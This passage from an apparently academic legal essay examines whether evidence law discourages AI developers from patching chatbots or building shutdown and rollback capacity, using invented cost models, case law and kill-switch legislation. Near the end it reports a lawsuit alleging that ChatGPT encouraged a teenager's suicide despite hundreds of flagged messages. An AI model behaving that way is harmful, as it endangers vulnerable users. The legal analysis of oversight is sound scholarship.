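The main judicial answer to the mass-producer argument is *Flaminio v. Honda Motor Co., Ltd* (1984), decided by the US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit. Forrest Flaminio had owned his Honda Gold Wing motorcycle for three days when it wobbled at speed and ran off the road, leaving him paraplegic. His lawyers had two blueprints that they said showed Honda making the front struts two millimeters thicker after the accident to reduce wobble. The trial judge excluded the blueprints, and the appeals court agreed.

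Judge Posner, who wrote the opinion, conceded that it might seem reckless for a company to learn of a danger and not correct it. "But accidents are low-probability events," he wrote. The company may decide to delay the repair because another accident may be much less likely than a lawsuit by the person already injured, who could make "devastating use" of it at trial.

Posner also rejected the idea that a company's size solves the problem. Wisconsin's supreme court had reasoned in *Chart v. General Motors* (1977) that the sooner a mass producer fixes a defect, the less the defect will cost it. Posner replied that "the effects of scale are symmetrical", because a larger company avoids more future claims by making a repair but also has more past accidents in which claimants can use the repair against it. The Wisconsin court had later doubted that defendants even know the rule, but Posner thought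 that a company like Honda, with hundreds or thousands of product liability suits, "must know all about it".

His last point is convincing for companies that size. The other two depend on numbers such as how many people have already been hurt and how many more would be hurt without a repair.

### Pricing a repair

The title of a 2010 *Columbia Law Review* article by the legal scholar Dan Kahan, listed in the Cultural Cognition Project's *Dan Kahan's Publications*, names three economic approaches to the repair decision: microeconomic, behavioral and political. The calculation here is purely microeconomic and assumes that the defendant estimates its costs correctly and cares only about them.

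In a hypothetical case, a defendant faces a pending claim for $50 million, with a 40 percent chance of losing. Removing the hazard costs $1 million, but if the jury hears about the fix, the chance of losing rises to 50 percent. That increase adds $5 million in expected liability, bringing the full cost of the fix to $6 million. The fix would save a mass producer $12 million in future liability, but would save a one-off defendant, such as the owner of a single building, only $2 million.

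| | Mass producer | One-off defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fix itself | $1m | $1m |
| Expected cost of the evidence | $5m | $5m |
| Future liability avoided | $12m | $2m |
| Decision if the jury hears about the fix | Makes it | Doesn't make it |
| Decision if the court excludes the evidence | Makes it | Makes it |

The evidence changes only the one-off defendant's decision, which is roughly what the Supreme Court of California assumed when it contrasted manufacturers with landowners.

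The rise from 40 to 50 percent is a guess, although its direction has some support. The Civil Jury Project's *Rethinking Evidence of Subsequent Remedial Measures* describes mock-jury experiments in which evidence of a fix helped claimants win but tended to lower their damages. If hearing about the fix led the jury to award $40 million instead of $50 million, the expected loss would be $20 million with or without the evidence, and both defendants would make the fix.

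Punitive damages could also persuade the one-off defendant to make the fix. If leaving a known hazard in place carried a one in ten chance of a $50 million punitive award, the fix would avoid another $5 million in expected damages. Its total benefit would be $7 million, and it would cost $6 million.

Uncertainty about the law has a similar effect. Carver notes that a manufacturer would have to estimate how many of its cases will go to courts that admit the evidence, courts that exclude it, and courts whose position is unclear. On the table's figures, the one-off defendant makes the fix only if it puts the chance of admission below one in five. A rule with many exceptions may not give the defendant that much confidence, which was Clark's complaint.

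Posner's point about scale also holds in this calculation. Neither defendant changes its decision if the pending and future claims are both ten times as large. But the mass producer changes its decision if only the pending claims grow, from one claim of $50 million to three, because the evidence then costs it $15 million, more than the $12 million of future liability that the fix avoids.

So the size of the company matters less than how many injuries have already happened compared with how many a repair would prevent. The mass-producer argument is strong when a product has just gone on sale and has hurt one person, because most of the potential claims are still in the future. It is much weaker when the product has hurt hundreds of people and the company plans to withdraw it next month.

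### Applying the argument to AI patches

A large AI developer resembles the mass producer in *Ault*, but in one respect it has a stronger reason to make repairs. When International Harvester changed the metal in its new gear boxes, Scouts already on the road still had the old ones. A developer that patches a hosted model changes it for every user at once, so the patch can prevent nearly all future injuries from that fault. In the drain case, where only one person has sued, a developer would be very unwise to leave the recipe in place to protect its defense, because more people could be injured and sue.

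Outside pressure also makes developers act quickly on visible faults. Google withdrew Gemma from its developer website within hours of Senator Blackburn's letter, before any court could have considered what the withdrawal proved. Developers also have commercial reasons to keep control of their models, and these would remain even if nobody sued them.

But the control inference could apply to more kinds of claim than the evidence in *Ault* did, which could make a patch more expensive for the developer. The iron gear box was relevant to claims about aluminum gear boxes. Similarly, the drain filter is relevant as proof of fault only to claims by people whom the chatbot told to mix drain cleaners. As proof of control, it could help anyone with a claim over the chatbot's output, including someone the chatbot defamed or gave bad medical advice, even though the filter prevents only one kind of injury.

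That could be expensive. Suppose the mass producer in the table also faces $100 million of unrelated claims, and the fix raises its chance of losing them by ten percentage points. That adds $10 million to the fix's expected cost, bringing the total to $16 million, and the company no longer makes the fix.

For most hosted chatbots, however, a rise of ten percentage points from one patch is hard to believe. When a developer updates a model as often as OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one more filter adds almost nothing to the plentiful evidence a claimant already has that the developer can change it. A developer that has left all changes to its customers has more reason to hesitate, because its first patch might be new evidence of control.

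The critics' argument is therefore strong for a large developer that already has the tools to patch its model and has just learned of a serious fault.

### Paying before there is a hazard

It is harder for the critics to explain why a developer would build shutdown capacity, because the developer has to pay for it before knowing of a particular hazard, whereas the mass producer in *Ault* knew that gear boxes had broken.

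Suppose the mass producer has to spend $1 million every year to be ready to make a fast fix, instead of $1 million once for the fix itself. Each year there is a one in ten chance that a hazard appears. If one does, being ready saves $12 million in future liability but costs $5 million through its effect on the pending claim, for a net gain of $7 million. At one in ten odds, that gain is worth $700,000 a year, which is less than the $1 million cost of being ready, so the company doesn't build the capacity.

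If courts ignored the evidence, readiness would be worth $1.2 million a year and the company would build it. The company would repair a known hazard whether or not the jury heard the evidence, but the evidence can still determine whether it prepares to make repairs. Posner's observation that accidents are rare applies more strongly here than in *Flaminio*, because even the first accident is uncertain when the company decides whether to prepare.

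The result depends heavily on how often hazards appear. With these figures, once the yearly chance of a hazard passes about one in seven, the company builds the capacity even if fast patching is treated as evidence of control. A chatbot with millions of users probably produces some fault worth fixing far more often than that. Its developer would want tools to change prompts and restore old versions for everyday reasons, and could also use them in an emergency.

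Everyday faults don't give developers a reason to build every kind of shutdown capacity, though. A developer may never need to cut off one group of users, revoke the credentials of thousands of agents at once, or disable a model without disrupting the hospitals that depend on it. Anthropic, for example, had no way to sort its users by nationality until the day it needed one. Such tools are useful mainly in rare events, and they would be the easiest for a developer to leave out of its budget if a lawyer objected.

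The other pressures the critics describe are also weaker before an accident. Newspapers report that a chatbot is recommending poisonous mixtures, but they seldom report that a company lacks a fast way to withdraw a feature it has never needed to withdraw. No one has yet put the company on notice of a specific danger, so a claimant would find it harder to argue for punitive damages. Regulators could require shutdown capacity in advance, as California's SB 1047 would have done, but then the incentive would come from the law, not from the company's own interest in avoiding lawsuits.

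Ignorance of the law may help the critics more when developers are deciding what to build than it does after an accident. Engineers often choose how to store and release software long before anyone consults a litigator, and they want to be able to undo their own mistakes. If they build the rollback system in the company's first month, the control inference can't discourage them, because they haven't thought about it. The inference could still affect a later request for money to make the system faster or to staff it at weekends.

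### Small developers and developers short of money

A small developer often looks more like the one-off defendant. It has fewer users, so a patch prevents fewer future claims, while a single pending lawsuit may threaten the whole company. It may also rent its model from a larger company and add only a prompt and a few filters. It can then plausibly say that the supplier controls the model, and quickly fixing the problem itself would weaken that defense. But its lawyers may already have told it that a second injury would ruin it, and changing a short prompt costs almost nothing. Avoiding even a few claims may be enough to justify the cheapest patches.

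The mass-producer argument also assumes that the company will be able to pay future claims. Lawyers call a company's inability to pay, as in Ramakrishnan's trillion-dollar example, the judgment-proof problem. *In Praise of Some Ex Post Regulation* (2016) defends incentives that apply after harm occurs. It answers three objections from the legal scholar Brian Galle, including this one, but its answer to this one is less confident than the other two.

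Suppose an AI developer has $10 million in assets and faces the same $50 million claim, with a 40 percent chance of losing. If it leaves the hazard in place, it has a 20 percent chance of facing a further $60 million claim. Its expected future liability is $12 million, the same as the mass producer's, but losing either claim would bankrupt it. A fix would cost $1 million and remove the risk of the second claim.

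Without the fix, the developer has a 48 percent chance of surviving both claims with its $10 million, so its owners keep $4.8 million on average. With the fix, they have $9 million at stake. If the jury hears about the fix, they have a 50 percent chance of winning the pending case and keep $4.5 million on average. If the court excludes the evidence, they have a 60 percent chance and keep $5.4 million on average. The owners therefore make the fix only if the jury won't hear about it, although a solvent company facing the same claims would make it either way.

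The owners count at most $10 million of a $60 million injury, and only if the company survives the first lawsuit. Such a developer may have better reasons to act, such as concern for its users or the hope of attracting investors. But the argument in *Ault* relies mainly on fear of future lawsuits, and that fear gives this developer much less reason to build shutdown capacity than it gives a company that expects to be able to pay.

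## The case for judging developers by the capacity they should have had

Both arguments so far rely on the assumption that a developer with less control over its model is harder to sue. That is true only if courts judge the developer by the control it actually had. They could instead judge it by the control a reasonable developer in its position would have kept. A company would then gain nothing in court by leaving out a rollback system.

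In the drain case, the developer says that users steer its chatbot. A court using this approach would decide whether a company that offers a chatbot to the public ought to be able to withdraw dangerous advice. If so, the court would treat the developer as in control whether or not it had the tools to withdraw the advice, so it would not need the eight-hour fix as evidence of control.

In ordinary lawsuits, courts could judge developers by the shutdown capacity they should have had, treating its absence as negligence or a design defect. Legislatures could also require the capacity by statute.

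### What each rule costs the developer

The earlier model, which used invented figures, assumed an incident every two years and shutdown capacity that cost $3 million a year and cut the harm per incident from $100 million to $60 million. The developer didn't build the capacity because it would also have raised the developer's chance of liability from 0.3 to 0.8.

Suppose courts judge the developer by the control it should have had, so its chance of liability is 0.8 whether or not it builds shutdown capacity. Building the capacity now lowers its costs from $40 million a year to $27 million, so the developer builds it.

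Courts could also remove the disincentive by refusing to hear evidence of shutdown capacity and patches. The chance of liability would then be 0.3 either way, and the developer would pay $15 million without the capacity or $12 million with it. The developer would still build the capacity, but by a much narrower margin.

| | Courts count actual control | Courts count the control it should have had | Courts exclude the evidence |
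|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of liability without / with capacity | 0.3 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.8 | 0.3 / 0.3 |
| Developer's yearly total without capacity | $15m | $40m | $15m |
| Developer's yearly total with capacity | $27m | $27m | $12m |
| Decision | Doesn't build | Builds | Builds |
| Harm per year after that decision | $50m | $30m | $30m |
| Damages paid per year | $15m | $24m | $9m |

Real shutdown systems may cost more than $3 million, so it matters how high the cost can go before a developer stops building them. If courts exclude the evidence, the developer builds the capacity only if running it costs no more than $6 million a year. If courts instead judge the developer by the control it should have had, that limit rises to $16 million, which is close to the $20 million of harm that the capacity prevents.

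Excluding the evidence also leaves more injured people without compensation. The developer pays for $9 million of the $30 million of harm it still causes each year, compared with $24 million under the stricter rule. The lower compensation may not bother someone who thinks that 0.8 overstates the developer's real responsibility, but exclusion protects the developer from strong claims as well as weak ones.

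### Missing capacity as negligence or a design defect

American courts have long been willing to treat missing equipment as a failure of care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs without working radio receivers missed the weather warnings that sent other tugs into harbor, and they lost their barges in a storm off the Atlantic coast. Only one tug line supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can lag in adopting available devices. The tug owner could not defend itself by saying it had no way to hear the forecast.

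Agency law has a similar rule for people who supervise others. As Kolt explains, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* makes a principal liable for harm caused by its own negligence in "selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling the agent". He suggests a comparable rule for companies that design, deploy and supervise AI agents. A company that released an agent with no way to revoke its passwords would have trouble showing that it had supervised the agent properly, so its lack of control would support a negligence claim against it.

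The *Restatement* limits this liability to foreseeable harm, and Kolt doubts that the limit suits AI agents, because their behavior is so hard to predict. This may be less of a problem for shutdown capacity than for other precautions. A developer can foresee that its chatbot will at some point say something dangerous and that someone will have to stop it, without foreseeing the chlorine recipe in particular.

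A claimant could also call the missing capacity a design defect, by comparing the chatbot with a feasible safer version in which engineers can switch off each feature separately. But courts would first have to accept that the chatbot is a product, and much of shutdown capacity isn't part of any product. Negligence more naturally covers staff and procedures, such as having an engineer on call at the weekend with permission to act.

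Causation limits both claims. The chatbot injured the woman in the drain case before anyone had complained, so even a switch that worked in one minute would not have helped her. Only people hurt later, while the developer was struggling to respond, could blame their injuries on the missing switch.

This limit can undo the incentive. In the model, the capacity would prevent $40 million of the harm from an incident, and the other $60 million would happen anyway. Suppose that claimants win 80 percent of the time when they sue over the preventable harm, but that courts still count only actual control for the rest, where claimants win 30 percent of the time. Without the capacity, the developer expects to pay 0.8 × $40 million plus 0.3 × $60 million, or $50 million per incident, which works out to $25 million a year. With the capacity, it still expects to pay $27 million a year, so it still doesn't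 build it.

Allowing a new claim for missing shutdown capacity is therefore not enough if courts still treat having that capacity as proof of control in other people's lawsuits. Courts would have to apply the same standard to the early victims' claims and treat the developer as in control of its chatbot because it should have been.

### Kolt's test of ability

Under Kolt's test, each company's liability depends on its ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. A court could consider the company's access to information such as safety test results, its ability to change the agent's design or operation, and its technical and financial resources.

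Whether the test solves the incentive problem depends on what counts as ability. Imagine two developers that supply similar agents to businesses. The first spends $3 million a year on a system that can cut off a misbehaving agent anywhere within minutes. The second spends nothing and can only email its customers. If a court measures ability as it stood on the day of the accident, the first developer bears more of the liability because it was far more able to prevent the harm. Oliver warned about this result, and Kolt proposed his test to avoid it. Measuring information the same way favors a developer that ran no safety tests, since it has no results to know about.

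The incentive disappears if a developer's ability includes whatever it could reasonably have acquired. Both developers had the money and the engineers to build a cutoff system, so the second gains no legal advantage from saving the $3 million. It could also have acquired some control without building much, for instance through contracts giving it the right to suspend the agent. That matters because companies can divide control on purpose, and Kolt cites research suggesting that AI companies may spread responsibility across their supply chains to make blame harder to place.

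Kolt's wording could refer to the control a company has or to the control it could have built. "Ability to alter the agent's design or operation" sounds like a power the company already has. But he also counts resources that "could support preventive measures", and a company that can afford a shutdown system has those resources even if it never builds one.

The broader reading also requires courts to choose the right date for judging ability. A developer that published its model's weights in March had no way to stop the copies in June, but in March it could have kept the model on its own servers. Ability has to include the control a developer could have kept when it released the model, or a company could escape liability by giving up control early enough.

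The second half of the test, the resources to remedy harm, helps injured people by directing claims toward companies that can pay them. But it also rewards a company for putting a risky agent into a subsidiary with little money.

### Requiring the capacity by statute

A legislature can require shutdown capacity before anyone is hurt and penalize a company for not having it. The company then has a reason to build it even if it thinks an accident is unlikely or would bankrupt it.

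Few governments have done this. Perez examined forty instruments on AI, including laws, technical standards and companies' own policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven. They are the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. His count includes laws that have passed but are not yet in force. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean acts provide for stopping an AI system in operation. The others provide for measures such as suspending a service or revoking a license to use it.

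A law can also order a company to stop a system without requiring the company to have the capacity to stop it. Under China's 2026 rules on human-like chatbots, a provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the chatbot's functions or stop the service. Korea's newer AI act requires companies to monitor and respond to safety accidents. Perez points out that this duty presupposes a capacity to stop the system, which the act does not require.

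Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires shutdown capacity in "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to select job applicants. The provider must design the system so that a human overseer can halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure. An ordinary chatbot giving advice about drains would usually fall outside this category. For the general-purpose models underneath such chatbots, the European Commission can require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power does not specify what the provider must build.

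The act also assigns duties by role, which may not match a company's ability to carry them out. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The original developer must then cooperate with the new provider and give it technical access, but no longer has the provider's duties for that system, even if it still runs the model. Perez observes that the duty to act can fall to the company less able to stop the system.

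California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further for large models. Its full-shutdown requirement covered training as well as the finished model and extended to some operators of computing clusters. Developers would also have had to state in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

The main federal proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it on July 23, 2026, as Lieu's office announced in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop the model from producing outputs, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern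 of use, and shut the system down.

Developers have little everyday use for some of these tools, and so little commercial reason to build them. The bill would partly make up for that. It is weaker on rollback, because the Secretary of Homeland Security would only have to consider requiring companies to be able to move operations to a backup or an earlier version. The Secretary could also order a company to act after a serious incident, such as unintended conduct by the system that kills ten people or does $100 million of economic damage.

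Fines could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the part of the act on emergency orders. In the model, when courts counted actual control, the developer saved $12 million a year by not building the capacity. One week of fines at the lower maximum would cost it $14 million. But the revenue threshold exempts most of the developers that could not pay for a serious accident, and they have the least reason to build the capacity voluntarily.

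The bill has not become law. Perez records that the House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection. In September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported plans for a Senate bill, but also that senators said none of the AI bills was advancing. *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reported that by November 26 Lieu had become chair of the House Democratic caucus and wanted Congress to pass the shutdown powers in the lame-duck session, the last weeks before newly elected members take their seats.

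Perez proposes a wider duty to maintain the capacity to stop, because an AI agent rarely runs in one place. He lists six points where someone could interrupt it: the model, its connections to other software, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the chips and the power supply. Different companies usually control these points, and stopping one may leave the others running. For example, if the developer stops the model, instructions the agent has already issued may still take effect.

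His proposal would require each company to maintain the capacity to stop the agent at the point that company controls, and to use it when ordered. The companies would also need a shared plan before deployment. He bases the duty partly on his incident data, in which the missing element for agents was usually technical. A developer could still leave the off switch to its customer, but the customer would then be legally required to keep it working.

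### How much capacity is enough

Lawmakers want kill switches, but Frazier (2026) writes in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified "remain dangerously unclear". A court judging a developer after an accident would face the same uncertainty in more detail. It might have to decide whether eight hours was too slow, or whether a company with twelve employees needed someone on call at night.

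Hindsight makes it harder to judge what capacity a developer should have had. Before June 2026, few people would have called Anthropic unreasonable for being unable to sort its users by nationality. A jury might, after hearing that this inability forced the company to withdraw two models from everyone. Jurors may also overlook the harm that a hasty shutdown can do, for instance to a hospital that relies on the model.

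One common way to judge reasonable care is to compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. This is easy in the model, where the capacity costs $3 million a year and prevents $20 million of harm. A real court would have only rough estimates of how often incidents happen and how much a faster response would help.

Courts could start from existing standards, although none of them is binding. The risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for mechanisms to disengage or deactivate AI systems. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 offers guidance on rollback plans and on turning features off. Microsoft's 2022 internal standard calls for teams to describe a system's rollback plan and how long a rollback takes to reach every endpoint. A court could fairly easily find that a developer with no rollback plan fell short of all three.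 The standards would help much less in deciding whether a developer that took four hours to roll back a system should have taken two.

The standard can work even if courts apply it imperfectly. In the model, a developer that faces a 0.8 chance of liability if it builds the capacity will still build it as long as its chance of liability without the capacity is above 0.54. Courts could fail to hold liable a fair number of developers that should have had the capacity, and developers would still be better off building it. The standard is therefore more useful for getting developers to build basic tools than for deciding how fast those tools should be.

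### Duties that companies meet on paper

A statute can be more specific than a jury, but a company may comply with it and still be unable to stop anything in practice. Perez describes a death on an escalator at a Massachusetts transit station in February 2026. The escalator had a stop button, marked as the law required. A man fell and his shirt caught in the steps, and riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button.

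The EU AI Act relies heavily on documents. Providers must assess their human oversight measures in a technical file and describe them in the system's instructions. If the file is missing, authorities can restrict or recall the system, but the act gives no public authority the power to use the stop button. It doesn't define a "safe state" either. A company using the system must suspend use if it has reason to think following the instructions creates a risk, but the company makes that judgment itself, and the provider wrote the instructions.

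The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar weakness. It requires an audit only after a company confirms that it has carried out an emergency order. The Secretary could investigate sooner, but the bill sets no schedule for testing whether the tools work. It also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within thirty days of discovering them, which is lenient because an emergency may arise before the defect is fixed.

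Regulators could reduce the problem with unannounced drills that time how long a developer takes to withdraw a feature. Lawsuits also help, because a claimant can show that a certified shutdown system failed when someone tried to use it. But a lawsuit comes only after the system has failed, and a developer that has never had a serious incident may not know that its shutdown system is broken.

### Models that anyone can download

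A duty to maintain shutdown capacity is hardest to apply to a model with published weights. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company only if it both operates the technology and offers it to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar. A company that only published weights would probably fall outside that definition. However, the Secretary would have to update the definition every year and consider how companies make their weights available.

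The exemption is reasonable as engineering, but a developer that doesn't want to maintain shutdown capacity could avoid the duty by publishing its model. A test of actual control lets developers avoid the duty in the same way.

Perez's proposal would close part of this gap. It would let regulators order companies that host models or rent out computing power to interrupt dangerous activity. Those companies could stop a downloaded model running on their own servers, but not a copy on a privately owned machine.

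In a negligence case, a jury can look further back, to the decision to publish, which Ramakrishnan thinks it could sometimes find careless. Losing the ability to stop the model is one risk of open release, and the jury would have to weigh it against the benefits to researchers, small companies and people who want to keep their data on their own computers. For a model that could help someone attack a power grid, the risk might well outweigh those benefits. For a small chatbot whose worst known fault is bad advice about drain cleaners, many reasonable developers would publish the weights. Someone injured by a copy of that chatbot would have to argue something else, such as that the developer tested it too little before release.

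## Whether the law treats the ability to fix a system as control

A developer has reason to fear its shutdown tools only if the law treats them as a sign that the developer controlled the system, and the law could do so to different degrees. A court could let the jury hear about a patch and decide what it shows. A legislature could go further and define control as the ability to fix the product, even if the company never uses that ability. The harshest rule would treat the speed of a fix as proof of control.

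In American evidence law, Rule 407 takes the mildest approach and only lets the jury hear about the patch. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), a law on defective products, defines control partly as the ability to supply software updates. It applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. Neither Rule 407 nor the directive gives special weight to how fast a developer releases a patch.

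### The ramp in *Clausen*

The First Circuit's *Clausen v. Sea-3, Inc.* (1994) is an example of a court admitting a later fix as evidence of control. In 1989 Eric Clausen, a pile driver, slipped on an icy ramp at a New Hampshire fuel terminal and injured his back. Storage Tank Development owned the dock, Sea-3 had a contractual right to use it, and Clausen's employer, Goudreau Construction, was doing building work there for Sea-3. Storage Tank and Sea-3 both said that Goudreau controlled the work site and should have cleared the ice. If the jury disagreed, it would have to decide whether Storage Tank or Sea-3 controlled the ramp.

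In April 1992 Storage Tank replaced the ramp with steps, at Sea-3's request. Storage Tank asked the trial judge to keep this from the jury, but he admitted it and told the jurors that the steps were "relevant only on the issue of control" and were not evidence of fault. The jury set Clausen's damages at $1,426,000 and put 37.5 percent of the blame on Storage Tank, 37.5 percent on Sea-3 and 25 percent on Goudreau.

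On appeal, Storage Tank argued that a change made three years later could not show who controlled the ramp in 1989. But its lawyer had not repeated his objection when the evidence came up at trial, so the appeals court looked only for "plain error", a standard that losing parties in civil cases rarely meet. The court upheld the verdict, holding only that the judge had not plainly erred in thinking the steps had some value as proof of control. It did not decide whether he had been right to admit the evidence.

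*Clausen* only weakly supports the idea that a fix establishes control, because the judge allowed the jury to consider the steps but nobody knows how much they influenced the verdict.

*Clausen* fits some AI disputes better than others. Suppose a hardware store runs the drain chatbot on a model rented from a supplier, and each company says the other controls the chatbot. The store passes on the husband's complaint and the supplier adds the filter. As in *Clausen*, one company asked for the fix and the other made it, so the woman could cite the filter as evidence that both had control.

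In the original drain case, however, the developer blames its users. No user could have added the filter, so it doesn't help a jury choose between the developer and the user the way the steps could help it choose between an owner and an occupier. The filter shows that the developer had general power over the chatbot, which the developer may never have denied.

### When the jury hears about the fix

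Courts enforce the condition that control must be in dispute. LexPlug's *Cameron v. Otto Bock Orthopedic Industry, Inc* summarizes a case in which the court excluded letters that an orthopedic company sent its customers after an injury, because the company contested neither control nor feasibility.

Judges sometimes make a concession an explicit condition of excluding evidence. In *Espeaignnette v. Tierney* (1994), a case about a machine called an edger, the trial judge provisionally excluded evidence of a later modification on condition that the company not dispute feasibility at trial. A judge could similarly exclude evidence of an AI developer's later patch on condition that the developer not dispute control.

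The developer might not have to give up its whole defense to keep the filter out of evidence. It could concede that it can change the chatbot's future answers but deny that it directed this particular conversation. The filter would then prove only what the developer had already conceded, so the judge would have a good reason to exclude it. The woman's lawyer would reply that the developer's choices shaped every answer the chatbot gave, so the real dispute about control is unresolved. It is hard to predict which side a judge would agree with, but a developer that can make such a narrow concession has much less reason to fear that its patches will be used against it.

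Even when the parties dispute control, the judge must consider whether the fix is relevant to it. Under guidance from the Commonwealth of Massachusetts, judges should determine whether a later measure is relevant to the issue the claimant offers it to prove. Massachusetts also admits evidence of safety measures that a defendant took before the accident for the same purposes, which would include a rollback system a developer had already built. The New York State Courts' *Subsequent Remedial Measures* allows evidence of a later measure to prove control when control is a material issue. Federal judges can exclude the evidence under Rule 403 if it would be too prejudicial, or can instruct the jury as the judge in *Clausen* did.

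In a case involving removable bumper pads, the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire noted that Rule 407 doesn't exclude fixes made by third parties, citing the appeal in *Espeaignnette* among other authorities. If a hospital adds its own filter to a rented chatbot, someone suing only the developer could therefore offer the filter even as evidence that the chatbot was defective. But on the question of control, the filter would help the developer, because it shows that someone else could change what the chatbot told patients.

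### Whether a routine update is a remedial measure

*Chlopek* and *Davol* conflict on how to treat changes that the claimant's injury did not prompt. The conflict matters to AI developers because they often could not say which injury, if any, led to an update.

In *Chlopek*, Denise Chlopek wore a cooling device continuously after foot surgery and lost most of a toe. The manufacturer later added a warning against using the device for more than twelve hours a day. She argued that the new label was not a remedial measure because safety concerns had not prompted it, but the appeals court held that the company's motive was irrelevant.

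Steven Johns sued over a mesh that a surgeon had used to repair his hernia in 2015. The manufacturers wanted to exclude evidence of everything they had done after the operation, claiming that all of it was irrelevant. Judge Edmund Sargus of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio rejected that claim in *In re Davol* (2021), calling it "a bludgeon when the Federal Rules of Evidence call for a scalpel". He considered the companies' responses to a 2017 government audit and a study they had begun because of new European regulations. Rule 407 did not apply to either, because Johns's injury had not prompted them.

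As McQuillan recounts, Sargus still excluded the audit as irrelevant and unduly prejudicial, but he was willing to admit the study to show that the companies could have done long-term testing before Johns's operation. An AI developer that creates a new safety test to comply with a regulation could likewise face the argument that it could have looked for the danger sooner.

McQuillan prefers the approach in *Davol* because a broader reading would let companies hide almost anything they did after an injury. Bexis (2022), who writes from the defense side on a blog about drug and medical device lawsuits, thinks *Davol* ignores the rule's text. Until 2011 the rule at least mentioned an injury "allegedly caused by an event", but the current wording doesn't mention causes.

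On the wording alone, Bexis has the better argument. He also cites rulings by the highest courts of Arizona, Iowa, South Carolina and Tennessee under their own versions of the rule. In the Tennessee case, *Martin v. Norfolk Southern Railway* (2008), the rule covered work that a railway did under corporate policy rather than in response to an accident. That reasoning would help a developer whose servers roll back automatically, but the Illinois decision about automatic dismissals of bus drivers would hurt that developer.

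*Who Knew?* (Boyko and Vacca, 2007) examines cases in which the defendant made a change before it knew that anyone had been hurt. In *Van Gordon v. Portland General Electric* (1985), a two-year-old slipped into a hot spring and was burned. Four months later, the owner replaced signs reading "HOT WATER" with much more explicit warnings, two months before it learned of the accident. Oregon's supreme court let the jury hear about the new signs because the owner could not have put them up in response to an injury it knew nothing about.

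Iowa's supreme court decided the opposite in *Doe v. Johnston* (1991). A patient had contracted HIV from a blood transfusion in 1985, and his surgeon began warning other patients of the risk in early 1986, before anyone knew this patient was infected. The court excluded evidence of those warnings because it wanted to protect people who improve safety as soon as they discover the need.

Boyko and Vacca point out that admitting such evidence is less likely to discourage improvements, because someone who knows of no injury probably doesn't expect a lawsuit. This is convincing for the owner of a hot spring, but much less so for a developer whose chatbot has millions of users and who can safely assume that a dangerous fault has already hurt somebody. If people the developer has not yet heard from could use later updates against it, its lawyers would have reason to worry about every update.

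A change can also be under way before the accident. In *Kaczmarek v. Allied Chemical* (1987), a hose came loose and sprayed a truck driver with sulfuric acid. Before the accident, the company had decided to replace the hose couplings, but it did so only afterwards. Judge Posner held that Rule 407 covered the replacement but not the earlier decision, so the jury could hear about the decision. So if the drain developer's engineers had scheduled the chlorine filter in March and released it after the woman's injury in April, she could use the March schedule to show that they already knew of the danger.

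For ordinary model updates, the disagreement about motive may matter less than it seems. In the later *In re Davol* order (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, December 2021), Judge Sargus considered a hernia patch implanted in 2007. The manufacturer changed the plastic in the patch's ring in 2014. The claimants said it did so for economic rather than safety reasons, but they still wanted to use the change to show negligence. Sargus could not see how the change was relevant to negligence before 2007 unless the company was trying to fix an unstable ring, and Rule 407 barred using such a fix to prove negligence. He left to a separate order the question of whether the claimants could use the change to show that the company should have warned patients after their operations.

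A claimant who wants to use a routine update to prove fault has the same difficulty. An update unrelated to the dangerous advice is weak evidence that the developer was careless, and Rule 407 excludes an update that the developer meant to stop the advice.

An update is useful as proof of control whatever its motive, because it shows that the developer can change the model. A court that follows *Chlopek* would admit it only if the developer disputes control. A court that follows *Davol* might decide that the update isn't a remedial measure, so the developer wouldn't have to dispute control for the update to be admitted. Even then, a developer that conceded control could ask the judge to exclude the update under Rule 403 as a waste of time. The new ramp in *Clausen* would also raise the question of what counts as a remedial measure, since Storage Tank replaced the old one because the concrete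 beneath it had settled.

### What families have alleged against chatbot companies

Lawsuits over chatbots already rely on what the companies were able to do. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him. According to their complaint, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, yet the company never ended a conversation. They contrasted this with ChatGPT's refusal of requests for copyrighted text. They also asked the court to order OpenAI to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide.

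The parents cite OpenAI's existing tools mainly to argue that it was at fault for not using them. The rules on later repairs don't protect OpenAI here, because the tools existed before the death. If OpenAI had had no system for flagging messages, the parents could not have cited the number of flagged messages in their complaint, although they could have argued that it should have built such a system.

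OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the death to misuse of ChatGPT, but introduced parental controls in September 2025. The parents might not need the exception for control to tell a jury about these features, because they pleaded strict product liability as well as negligence. Under *Ault*, a later safety feature could serve directly as evidence for the strict liability claim that the earlier product was defective.

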